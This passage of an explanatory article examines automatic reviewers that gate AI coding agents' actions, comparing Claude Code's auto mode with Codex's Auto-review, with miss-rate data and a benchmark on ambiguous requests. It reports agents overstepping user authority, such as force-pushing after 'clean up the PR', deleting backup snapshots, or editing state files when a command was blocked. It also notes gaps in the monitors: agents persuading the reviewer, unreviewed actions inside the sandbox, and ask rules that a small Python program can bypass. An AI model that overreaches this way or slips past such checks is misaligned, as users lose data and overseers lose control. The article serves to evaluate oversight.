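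Someone has to set the boundary, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. The disk clean-up shows a harder limit, because the agent needs access to the snapshots to do the job, and that access also lets it delete the customer records. The engineer could have the agent test the clean-up on a copy of the server, but it eventually has to work on the real disk.

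With an automatic reviewer, the harness still holds each action, but a model decides whether to release it instead of a person. Any action the model releases runs without the engineer's approval, whatever checks it has passed. A developer can also combine the reviewer with a sandbox, so that an action released by mistake does less damage.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in what Anthropic calls auto mode. An action goes through up to five steps.

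1. Tools that only read, such as file search, run at once, and so do actions that match the user's narrow allow rules. Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, until the user leaves auto mode.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, on the grounds that the user can inspect them with version control.
3. A model gives everything else, including shell commands, a fast yes-or-no check. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
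4. If the fast filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The command to delete the 14 snapshots would reach the slower check. The engineer asked for free disk space and said nothing about backups, and under the model's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The model should therefore block the command, and the agent might compress the logs instead or ask her about the snapshots. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the program when the run reaches the limit on blocked actions.

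The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a file. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach, possibly because the longer record gave the agent's framing more influence.

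This makes the reviewer better at judging what the user asked for than what an action will do. Suppose the engineer had written "delete the old snapshots". The reviewer would be shown a clear instruction that covers all 14, but not the upgrade log that raises doubt about deleting one of them. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about an action's effects, such as which unsaved code changes a command could discard.

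According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the tool denies an action if the check fails to return a verdict. A fault in the reviewer therefore stops work rather than letting unreviewed actions run.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

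| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check sees only what the fast filter has flagged. It can release a harmless action that the filter stopped by mistake, but it can't catch a dangerous one that the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the number of blocks, including the correct ones. The table implies that the slower check releases about 95% of the harmless actions it examines and about 11% of the dangerous ones:

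misses = 6.6% + (93.4% × 11%) ≈ 17%

Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The slower check then prevents about 810 mistaken blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. This is probably a good trade for most coding, although after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to retry. On a production database, one bad deletion could do more harm than 810 retries.

A person could do the slower check instead of the model, but would have to be unusually good to match it. With the same invented numbers, the person would read about 860 flagged actions out of every 10,000 actions and would have to refuse about 89% of the dangerous ones among those flagged. The best group of human reviewers in the experiments on catch rates caught 76%.

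The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In the later study with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the commands, but the commands in that study were clearly dangerous.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the model treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

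An engineer who reads each proposal would often know what she had and hadn't approved. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, but a substantial improvement for those who had turned the prompts off.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent had done and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

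Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the share was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised test. People who work on production systems, where agents have more opportunity to do serious damage, may have kept manual approval, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But people use auto mode for longer tasks, in which an agent takes more actions and has more chances to go wrong, and this could make auto mode look less safe than it is.

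Different flagging rates could also make one mode look safer than the other. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include ten with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all of these. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions will be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share of each kind that its systems flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

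Even with manual approval, some harmful actions may have run under users' allow rules without a person approving them, and Anthropic doesn't report how many did. The comparison is still useful evidence against the assumption that a session with prompts is safer than one without. It can't show that switching a given user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

### When the request is ambiguous

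Auto mode did much worse when independent researchers tested it on a harder set of tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests about deploying and running software. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which systems the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

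Some of the misses occurred because auto mode lets edits inside the project folder run without a check by the reviewing model. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files, agents often edited a file that records a system's state because the usual command was unavailable, and the miss rate was 92.9%. Version control can restore such a file, but it can't necessarily undo what the system did after reading it. The model also missed 70.3% of the 160 actions it did examine.

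Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work. Their benchmark concentrates on cases of unclear authority, where Anthropic also found most of its misses. It appeared in April 2026, soon after auto mode, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The benchmark may still be a closer match for the disk clean-up than Anthropic's test, because "free disk space" has a clear aim but an unclear scope, like the requests Ji and colleagues wrote.

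### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, called Auto-review, lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox. A separate agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as connecting to a blocked website or editing a file outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that Codex needs approval for the same actions as before, but from a model instead of a person.

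Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The sandbox therefore accounts for most of the actions that need no approval, and the reviewer removes nearly all the remaining prompts. People now get about one interruption where they used to get 200. But the high approval rate can't show whether the reviewer made the right decisions, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate can't show it for people. The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent transferred data its user hadn't meant to share, weakened security or did something irreversible.

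The figures don't show which product is better, even though that rate beats auto mode's 83%, because the cases were different and OpenAI's were synthetic. The designs also differ in what the reviewer can see. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, and can occasionally look things up without changing anything. In principle, it could list the remaining backups before deciding whether to allow the snapshots to be deleted. The disadvantage is that it also reads the agent's account of why the deletion is safe, which Anthropic chose to withhold from its own reviewer.

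A user can overrule a denial in Codex, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. Codex abandons the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI warns that the reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox. If the sandbox includes the snapshot folder, the agent can delete the backups without review, much as auto mode lets it edit files in the project folder without review. OpenAI therefore advises users to fix a badly set sandbox boundary before they loosen the reviewer's instructions.

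### From exception to default

Claude Code still required approval for each action by default in March 2026. That month, Anthropic announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview that users had to switch on, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. By November, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan.

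A few sessions still start in manual mode, including those of organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law and those that run with no user present. When no user is present, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a shared project's own settings files can't switch its users to auto mode.

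The change made the looser gate the default, so a user who wants to keep the stricter one now has to change the settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations. A user who never changes the settings won't be following that advice.

She can follow it without approving every action again. An explicit ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so the engineer can write a rule for deleting snapshots and leave the rest to the automatic reviewer. The deletion then stays at level 5 while the agent's other work runs at level 7 or higher. A sandbox or a restricted account is a safer barrier, because an ask rule can miss the two-line Python program.

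The value of the engineer's review depends on how many dangerous actions the automatic reviewer misses. In the invented week, three of the 40 irreversible proposals are dangerous. If the automatic reviewer misses 17% of those, it lets through about 0.5 a week. An engineer who spends 40 minutes reviewing the 40 proposals and refuses 75% of the remaining dangerous ones will stop about 0.4 a week, which takes roughly an hour and three-quarters of her time for each one stopped.

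She may do much worse on the dangerous actions that the automatic reviewer misses. If she refused only about 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about one every nine months. But if her requests are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench and the automatic reviewer misses 81% of the dangerous actions, about 2.4 a week will get past it. The same 40 minutes of careful review would then stop about 1.8 of them, or one every 22 minutes.
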